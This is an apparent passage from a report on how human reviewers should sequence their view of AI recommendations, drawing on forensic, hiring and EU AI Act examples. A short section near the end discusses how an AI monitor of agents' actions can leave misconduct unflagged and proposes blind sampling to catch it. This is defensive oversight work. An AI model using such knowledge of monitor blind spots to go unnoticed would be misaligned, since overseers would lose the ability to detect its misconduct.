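So far, the reviewer has been equally likely to adopt right and wrong advice. Real reviewers do a little better than that. Let *r*₁ be the probability that she adopts the AI's answer when it is right and hers is wrong, and *r*₀ the probability that she adopts it when it is wrong and hers is right. The catch rate is then *h*(1 − *r*₀), and the pair beats the AI alone when

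(1 − *r*₀) / (1 − *r*₁) > *p*(1 − *h*) / ((1 − *p*)*h*).

The right-hand side is the break-even cost ratio again. With *p* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8, the reviewer must be at least 2.25 times as likely to keep her own answer against wrong advice as against right advice. The face-matchers in Kokje and colleagues' experiment adopted wrong advice 16% of the time and right advice about 59%, so they kept their own answers 84% and 41% of the time, a ratio of about 2.05. A reviewer with the same rates would catch 67% of the AI's errors and reach an accuracy of 89.3%, just below the AI's 90%. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, she would need a ratio of about 25, far above any in these experiments.

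A human check on a very accurate AI may still be worthwhile, since the errors the reviewer catches may be the serious ones. But an organisation can't justify the check by expecting her to raise average accuracy. Small trials can also make a reviewer look more accurate than the AI by chance. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right in seven cases out of ten, and a person accepts seven of its answers at random and reverses the other three. She gets 58% right on average, but has an 18% chance of beating the AI in those ten cases.

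A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious lowers both *r*₀ and *r*₁, but one who gets better at spotting flaws can lower *r*₀ without rejecting more good advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures the first change as criterion and the second as sensitivity, in language models that check other systems' recommendations.

The break-even point depends on how much judging first lowers each probability. If it lowers both by the same amount, a missed error must still be 2.25 times as harmful as a wrong override for judging first to break even. If it lowers *r*₀ by 20 points and *r*₁ by only 10, the required ratio halves to about 1.1. If it lowers only *r*₀, as it roughly did for Yan's trainee teachers, the only remaining drawback is the reviewer's time.

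A reviewer who relies less on the AI also loses less accuracy when the AI develops a fault. If the AI's accuracy drops unnoticed from 90% to 50%, the reviewer in the original example gets 71% of cases right with *r* = 0.3 and 56% with *r* = 0.8. This 15-point advantage is three times the accuracy lost by having the lower *r* while the AI is working properly.

However, asking a reviewer to judge first doesn't guarantee a lower *r*. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, then made it worse in stages, until it got all of the last ten cases wrong. Because the AI was always wrong in that stage, participants' accuracy was also their catch rate.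 It was 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who judged first. With 24 people in each group, this gap could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that judging first protected participants.

The participants who judged first gave unaided answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that, as disagreements became more common, participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

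## In what order should an overseer see the AI's output?

For a case with a single answer, the best-supported order is to read the evidence, record an answer, look at the AI's answer, and then enter a final answer on a blank form. This order doesn't always help, and it takes extra time.

A shortlist is harder to check, because the AI has made most of its decisions before the reviewer opens it. A recruiter can rate a CV before she sees its score, which helps her reject people the AI wrongly included. To find people it wrongly left out, she has to search beyond the list, which may already have influenced what she looks for.

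The table compares eight sequences, and an organisation can combine several of them.

| Sequence | What the reviewer does | Main cost | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging every case first | Records an answer, then sees the AI's | Time, and some good advice refused | Few cases, serious errors |
| Judging a random sample blind | Works AI-first except on cases the software picks | Protects only the sample | Large volumes |
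| Written criteria first | Fixes the requirements before opening the list | A few minutes, some rigidity | Hiring, grants |
| Searching first | Looks for candidates before opening the list | Duplicated work | Finding what the list left out |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Sees evidence for and against each answer | More correct AI answers rejected | Few possible answers, an AI that is often wrong |
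| Hidden or shuffled ranks | Sees the list without scores or in random order | More reading | Short lists of similar candidates |
| AI's answer only on disagreement | Answers, and sees the AI's answer only if it differs | Shared errors go unnoticed | Human and AI errors that rarely overlap |
| Second reviewer without the AI | Judges separately from a colleague who uses the AI | About twice the labour | Decisions that are hard to reverse |

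### Judging first, always or on a sample

Having the overseer judge every case before seeing the AI's output works best when the file contains enough evidence to expose a bad recommendation, as it did for Yan's trainee teachers. The final form should start blank, unlike the mock judges' form, which had the AI's answer as the default.

An organisation with thousands of cases may find it impractical to have reviewers answer every case before seeing the AI's output. It can instead show them the output first in most cases and have the software withhold it in a random tenth until they have answered. The difference in how often reviewers catch errors in the two groups then shows how much seeing the output first weakens the check.

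However, the blind sample produces results slowly. If 100 of 1,000 cases are blind and the AI is wrong in 10% of them, the sample will contain only about ten AI errors. With so few errors, a measured catch rate of 56% would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way. Someone also has to work out the right answers, including for some cases where the reviewer and the AI agree, because both can make the same mistake.

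Reviewers' answers may not be fully independent of the AI even when they give them before seeing its output. Glickman and Sharot's participants gradually adopted an AI's bias even though they always answered first. An organisation can check for this by giving some of the same cases to people who never use the system.

### Deciding what to look for before opening the list

People's standards can change when they see something to compare a case with. Before comparing fingerprints, an examiner decides whether a mark from a crime scene is clear enough to use. *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* (Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim) reports that examiners were more inclined to accept a mark when they saw it next to a non-matching print than when they saw it alone.

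A recruiter who works out what a job requires while reading an AI's list could adjust her standard in a similar way. She can guard against this by writing down the essential requirements, and what she would accept in place of each, before she opens the list. She should be free to change them later, but a log should show what she changed and which CV she had just read. The criteria should also come from the client, because if an AI wrote the job description, committing to its requirements in advance would only preserve the AI's influence.

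For candidates the AI's list leaves out, the closest equivalent of judging first is searching first. The recruiter runs her own search, saves her keywords and marks some candidates before she opens the list. Research on part-list cueing suggests that she would use a wider range of keywords this way than if she saw the list first. But some recruiters at Jobindex learned useful job titles from search results, and a recruiter who searches first can't use anything the list could have taught her in that search.

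As a compromise, the reviewer can search briefly, open the AI's list and then search again. Suppose she starts with "project manager", notices "delivery lead" on the list and adds it to her second search. The log then shows which terms she thought of on her own and which she added after seeing the list. This duplicates some work, because many of the people she finds in the first search will also be on the list.

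### Ranked lists in fingerprint work

Fingerprint examiners have worked with computer-made shortlists for decades. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) compares a mark from a crime scene with a large database and ranks the most similar prints. An examiner then typically compares the top 10 to 20 with the mark, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023), which describes the Dutch police's system.

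*Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) reports an experiment in which 23 examiners worked through thousands of such lists as part of their normal casework. The researchers placed the true match at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom, and left it out of some lists. When examiners identified the wrong print, it was more likely to be one near the top, even when the true match was further down. Position mattered most when examiners spent little time on a comparison. The system's similarity scores for the matching prints made no difference.

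Some of this may be a reasonable habit. An examiner who usually finds the true match in first place learns to expect it there, and she will do worse when researchers move it. But the same habit makes a reviewer likely to miss the ranking mistakes she is supposed to catch.

Shuffling the list would remove the clue, but it can require many more comparisons. Suppose the match is first in a list of 15 prints 95% of the time, and otherwise is equally likely to be in any lower place. An examiner who reads from the top and stops at the match makes 1.4 comparisons on average. If the list is shuffled, she makes an average of eight. In 2023, the Dutch police were considering whether to remove the scores and shuffle the list, but Gibb and Riemen wanted more research first.

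People still favour whoever is at the top of a shuffled list, so shuffling only gives that advantage to a random candidate. Shuffling makes sense when the candidates are about equally good, or when several reviewers each see a different random order. But a single recruiter with a long list of mixed quality would lose a useful order.

Hiding the AI's confidence scores is less burdensome. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 members of the public to compare a picture of a robber with three faces that software had supposedly found. The researchers had randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each face's similarity to the robber on a seven-point scale, giving the face with the highest score 4.2, the middle one 3.6 and the lowest 3.2.

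Yet the scores didn't affect whom participants picked. Of the 110 who identified a face as the robber's, 34.5% chose the one with the highest score, 31.8% the middle one and 33.6% the lowest. Hiding scores may therefore matter most when a reviewer passes a rating to someone else, who makes the decision. Hiding them would not have prevented the main error in this experiment, which was that about three quarters of participants picked someone even though all three people shown were presumably innocent.

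### Unmasking evidence in stages

Linear sequential unmasking is a forensic procedure that controls what an examiner sees and when. As *Context Management Toolbox* (2015) describes it, the examiner first analyses the trace from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's sample, and records her conclusions and how confident she is in them. Then she sees the suspect's sample. She can revise tentative judgements fairly freely, but changing a confident one may require a blind review by another examiner. A stricter version forbids changing confident judgements at all.

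This caution came partly from a mistake in 2004, when the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. *Biased and Biasing*, a 2025 review of bias in the justice system, reports that the FBI's laboratory later put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, partly because investigators had found circular reasoning, with examiners using the suspect's print to decide what they saw in the mark.

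*Context Management Toolbox* also cites an FBI study in which examiners who made wrong identifications had often substantially changed their first analysis after seeing the suspect's print. That makes late changes suspicious, but unclear marks could cause both more changes and more errors. Itiel Dror, a co-author of the fingerprint-list experiment, also helped develop the procedure, so much of the evidence and advocacy comes from the same researcher.

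Limits on revision can be useful in AI review if the reviewer's confidence is a good guide to her accuracy. Suppose she disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no cases. She is confident in 40 of them and right in 28 of those. She is unsure in the other 60 and right in 18 of those. Keeping her confident answers and adopting the AI's answer in the rest gets 28 + 42 = 70 cases right, while always following the AI gets 54 right. But if she is right in 46% of cases whether or not she feels confident, the same rule gets only about 51 right, and she should always follow the AI. Yan's teachers were fairly confident even in wrong answers, so an organisation should test whether its reviewers' confidence tracks their accuracy before it adopts such a rule.

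A newer version of the procedure, described in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, covers more kinds of information and has experts start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. In AI review, that means reading the original file first and seeing the AI's recommendation last. AI summaries fall in between. A reviewer may need a summary to get through a long file, but the AI has already selected what it includes, so she should at least check some passages of the original before she answers.

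The Dutch police build much of this into their software. Examiners finish analysing a mark before the system shows them a candidate's print, and they never see the person's name. They also don't handle marks from their own region.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The AI could also make no recommendation. Tim Miller, who co-wrote *Towards the New XAI*, has proposed what he calls evaluative AI, which shows a person the evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to her.

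Le and colleagues tested this with house prices. Their system calculates how strongly each feature of a house supports an answer:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | answer) / P(feature | any other answer)].

If 60% of expensive houses are new but only 20% of other houses are, an expensive house is three times as likely to be new. Being new therefore has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "expensive". A negative weight counts against the answer.

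The 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, and the AI was wrong about half of them. One group saw the AI's answer with the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the answer, and the rest saw the evidence for all three prices but no recommendation. The table shows average percentages.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
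|---|---|---|
| Its answer and the evidence for it | 74 | 18 |
| The evidence for its answer only | 54 | 41 |
| The evidence for all three prices | 53 | 24 |

Showing the evidence for every answer made people much less likely to rely on the AI's wrong answers and only slightly more likely to reject its correct ones. It took no extra time, since each group spent about 18 minutes on the whole task.

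The balance would change with a more accurate AI. If the same percentages held for an AI that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, people who saw all the evidence would accept about 21 fewer wrong answers but reject about 59 more correct ones. Some of those 21 cases might still end in a wrong answer, because someone who rejects "medium" can still choose wrongly between "low" and "high". By this count, evaluative AI reduces total mistakes only if the AI is right less than about 76% of the time. With a more accurate AI, it makes sense only if missed errors do more harm than wrong overrides.

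Hiding the recommendation also doesn't remove the AI's influence. The system recommends whichever answer has the most total evidence, so a participant who adds up the weights can often work out the recommendation. For one house, all the evidence seemed to favour a medium price, and every participant chose it, although the true price was high.

Hiring software could show which job requirements a CV supports and which it doesn't, without a match score or ranking. That would give a recruiter something to check, but the AI would still determine which parts of the CV count as evidence.

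### Disagreement and second reviewers

Showing the AI's answer only when it contradicts the reviewer's saves her from reading advice that wouldn't change anything. In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, the AI's answer appeared for only about 15% of the pairs, judging from the published percentages. The AI was right in almost two thirds of those disagreements, so people had good reason to take them seriously. But they caught fewer of the AI's errors this way than when they saw all its answers from the start.

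Nothing prompts a second look at shared errors either, and these occurred in about 2% of all pairs. One possible remedy is to ask for a second look at every disagreement and at an equal number of randomly chosen agreements, without saying which is which. Reviewers could then no longer infer from the prompt that the AI had found a mistake. Kokje and colleagues' experiment did not test this, and it would roughly double the number of second looks.

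A second reviewer who never sees the AI's answer gives stronger protection. The organisation must also hide the first reviewer's answer from her, or the AI can influence her through it. *Biased and Biasing* describes an April 2024 case in which an Oregon court excluded testimony that another firearms examiner had verified a result. The verifier had known the original examiner's conclusion before doing the analysis, and the court saw this as a reason to doubt the verification's value.

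When a Dutch police examiner matches a mark to a print, two more examiners analyse the mark independently. If they disagree, three others can each examine it and then meet to discuss it, and if they still can't agree, the most cautious opinion stands. But the two verifiers are only partly blind, because the system shows them the print their colleague picked out. For a true second opinion on a shortlist, another recruiter should search the candidate database herself.

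The organisation should combine the two opinions by a rule, such as sending disagreements to a third person. Giving both opinions to the original reviewer seems to help less. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) always showed some participants a second opinion along with an AI's judgement of whether a film review was positive. These participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its correct ones and took longer. Their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Telling them that the second opinion came from a person rather than another AI made no difference.

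Blind second review takes so much labour that most organisations will reserve it for a random sample or for decisions that are hard to reverse. In hiring, it is sensible to start with the applicants the software rejects, because a person might otherwise never look at them.

### Keeping the reviewer's answer from the AI

The AI shouldn't see the reviewer's answer first either, because it may repeat her ideas back to her, as the chatbot in Everett and colleagues' trial often did.

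The safest procedure is to run the AI on the case alone and save its output before the reviewer starts, without showing it to her. She records her answer in a separate system, and the software then reveals both answers. The AI can still help compare them afterwards, as long as the organisation keeps the AI's original output and doesn't count the comparison as another independent opinion.

The reviewer's opinion can also reach the AI indirectly. A recruiter might paste her notes into the prompt, or the software might learn from which CVs she opens. If the AI then ranks similar people higher, its list partly reflects her earlier preferences. That may help her find more candidates she likes, but it makes the list less useful as a check on her judgement.

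### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but doesn't specify the order in which overseers should see information. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the article, overseers should be able to understand a system's limitations, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and interrupt it when necessary.

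Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the warning hardly changed how often people followed the AI's errors while it was helping them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) analyses the legal consequences of naming this bias in the Act and concludes that effective safeguards will need more research on how people interact with AI.

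The Act treats AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Employers who use them must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee them. The power to override an AI shortlist means little unless the recruiter can also look at the people the AI left out.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a recent amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as recruiting software, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028.

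The Act comes closest to prescribing a review procedure in its rules for systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, at least two people must verify a match independently of each other before anyone acts on it, but they don't have to form an opinion before they see the AI's match.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, published in May 2026, don't set an order for reviewing a system's output. They help companies determine whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Duball in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Technical standards could be more specific, but organisations are still developing them, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the process is under scrutiny. National regulators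 may offer more detail, so an employer in Spain, for example, should also check the human oversight guide from AESIA, the country's AI regulator.

DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides. This is more useful if reviewers judge before seeing the AI's output, because the record then also shows when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing it.

### Review work at AI developers

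AI developers also have people score models' answers, and use the scores to train or test models. The raters sometimes read another AI's critique or proposed label first. A critique can point out a flaw that a rater would have missed, but it can also draw her attention away from flaws it doesn't mention.

The most closely related recent studies don't settle which order is better for this work. Shi and colleagues compared raters who had an AI's list of possible answers with raters who didn't, but they did not vary the order. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They varied several features of the task, but not whether people judged before seeing the AI's figure. The case for having raters judge first therefore rests mostly on experiments with teachers, doctors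 and others outside AI development.

Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. A developer should therefore make rejecting an AI's label as easy as accepting it, and perhaps ask for the correction later or from someone else. In the same study, people who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, and bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect.

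Developers often judge the quality of labels by how often raters agree, but this can mislead them if the raters all saw the same AI suggestion. Suppose two raters each label 80% of yes-or-no items correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of items. If each instead copies an AI's label half the time without judging the item, and the AI is right 90% of the time, their agreement rises to 79%. But on the items the AI gets wrong, each rater's accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, and the chance that both are wrong rises from 4% to 36%. A new model trained on these labels may learn the AI's mistakes.

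A better sequence is for the rater to score the answer, read the critique and then score the answer again. The developer can use the second score for training if it proves more accurate, and keep the first to measure how much the critique changes her judgement. If scoring every answer twice takes too long, scoring a random sample twice is enough.

Staff who read cases flagged by an AI monitor have a problem much like the recruiter's. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 records of AI agents' actions and flags 1,000 of them. Misconduct occurred in 200 of the flagged records and 100 of the unflagged ones. People who read only the flagged records can't find those 100, however carefully they judge. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged records would contain about one of them.

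Reviewing records that the monitor almost flagged is more efficient. The developer could mix 500 of these with the 1,000 flagged records and hide the flags and the monitor's reasons until the reviewer has answered. She would have 50% more records to read, but her agreement with the monitor would be stronger evidence that it was right. If a delay could be dangerous, she should see the flag at once, and the developer can use the blind procedure later to check how well the monitor and its reviewers are working.

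### Testing the order on real cases

An organisation can test the order on its own reviewers rather than rely on experiments from other fields. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), first released as *Better Together*, reports a recruitment trial that is a good model for part of the design. Two of its authors are affiliated with micro1, the company whose AI interviews the trial tested.

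The researchers advertised four technical jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed an interview with the AI. They randomly assigned each applicant to recruiters who saw either the AI's report or only the CV and a score based on it. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone the recruiters had shortlisted, without seeing the AI's reports or knowing which group each candidate came from. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. With 140 finalists, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 34 percentage points.

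This trial varied what recruiters saw but not when they saw it. Each recruiter also stayed in one group throughout, so differences between recruiters could have affected the result. A trial of order can avoid this by having the software randomize the order for each case, so that every reviewer works in both orders. The drawback is carry-over, where seeing the AI's output on one case can affect how a reviewer judges the next. Including a few reviewers who work without the AI throughout would show how large this effect is.

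To measure the catch rate, the organisation plants errors in the AI's output for cases where it already knows the right answer, preferably mistakes the AI has made before. Some reviewers see the AI's output first, and others see it only after judging the case themselves. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, and the software must stop planted errors before anyone acts on them. The trial should also count how often reviewers overturn correct AI answers.

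The number of planted errors needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a fall from 56% to 46%, the calculation is

7.84 × (0.2464 + 0.2484) / 0.01 ≈ 390.

So the trial needs about 390 planted errors per group, or 780 in total. Detecting a fall of only five points would take about 1,560 per group.

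If one case in 20 contains a planted error, 780 errors require 15,600 cases. An organisation that reviews 300 cases a day would need 52 working days. Planting errors more often would be faster, but reviewers might notice and become more suspicious than usual.

The formula assumes that the results are independent. Some reviewers catch more errors than others whatever the order, so the trial would need to be larger if each reviewer worked in only one order. With 20 planted errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05 between one reviewer's results, the required number of results nearly doubles, to about 760 per group. Randomising the order for each case largely avoids this increase.

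### A trial for recruiters

At Jobindex, the software could randomly assign each vacancy to one of three groups. In the first group, the recruiter would see the AI's list at the start, as she does now. In the second, she would see it only after running her own search and saving, say, ten candidates. In the third, she would never see it. The system would still produce and store a list for every vacancy, so the researchers could check whether the three groups had similar jobs and candidates.

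The analysis should keep each vacancy in its assigned group even if the recruiter doesn't open the list. That would solve the main problem with the existing comparison, which is that recruiters chose which lists to check. Withholding the list for some vacancies wouldn't be a drastic change, since recruiters already skip it often.

The researchers need to log every search term and filter, the order of the results, the CVs the recruiter opened and the people she contacted, all with timestamps. From her final choices alone, they couldn't tell whether the list changed her keywords or only her choices among the people she found.

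A fair comparison also has to allow for people the reviewer has already taken from the list. In all three groups, it should count only candidates who weren't on the stored list. It should then divide the number of women contacted by the number of suitable women outside the list, and do the same for men. If women's share of these contacts differs between the groups, the candidates already taken can't be the explanation.

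Recruiting rarely has one right answer, but the researchers can still test whether recruiters notice omissions. They could remove from the list a few candidates whom blind assessors have rated highly for that vacancy, leave them in the database, and record how often recruiters find them. The researchers should restore these candidates to the list before the recruiter finishes, so that nobody loses a chance at a job.

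Afterwards, assessors should rate a mix of people the recruiter contacted and people she passed over, using criteria written before the list was opened. The assessors shouldn't know the group, or whether each person came from the list or a search. The client company could also judge the candidates blind, as the hiring manager did in Aka and colleagues' trial, if Jobindex doesn't tell it how the recruiter found each one.

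By the formula, detecting a rise from 45% to 47% in women's share of the people found by searching would take about 9,700 people per group. At 20 people per vacancy, that would be fewer than 500 vacancies if the genders of people contacted for the same job were independent. But they tend to be the same, because some occupations are mostly male and others mostly female. With an assumed correlation of 0.25 within vacancies, each group would need about 2,800 vacancies. Kaya and Bogers's analysis covered about 2,200 Jobindex vacancies per month, so at that rate a trial with three groups would take about four months.
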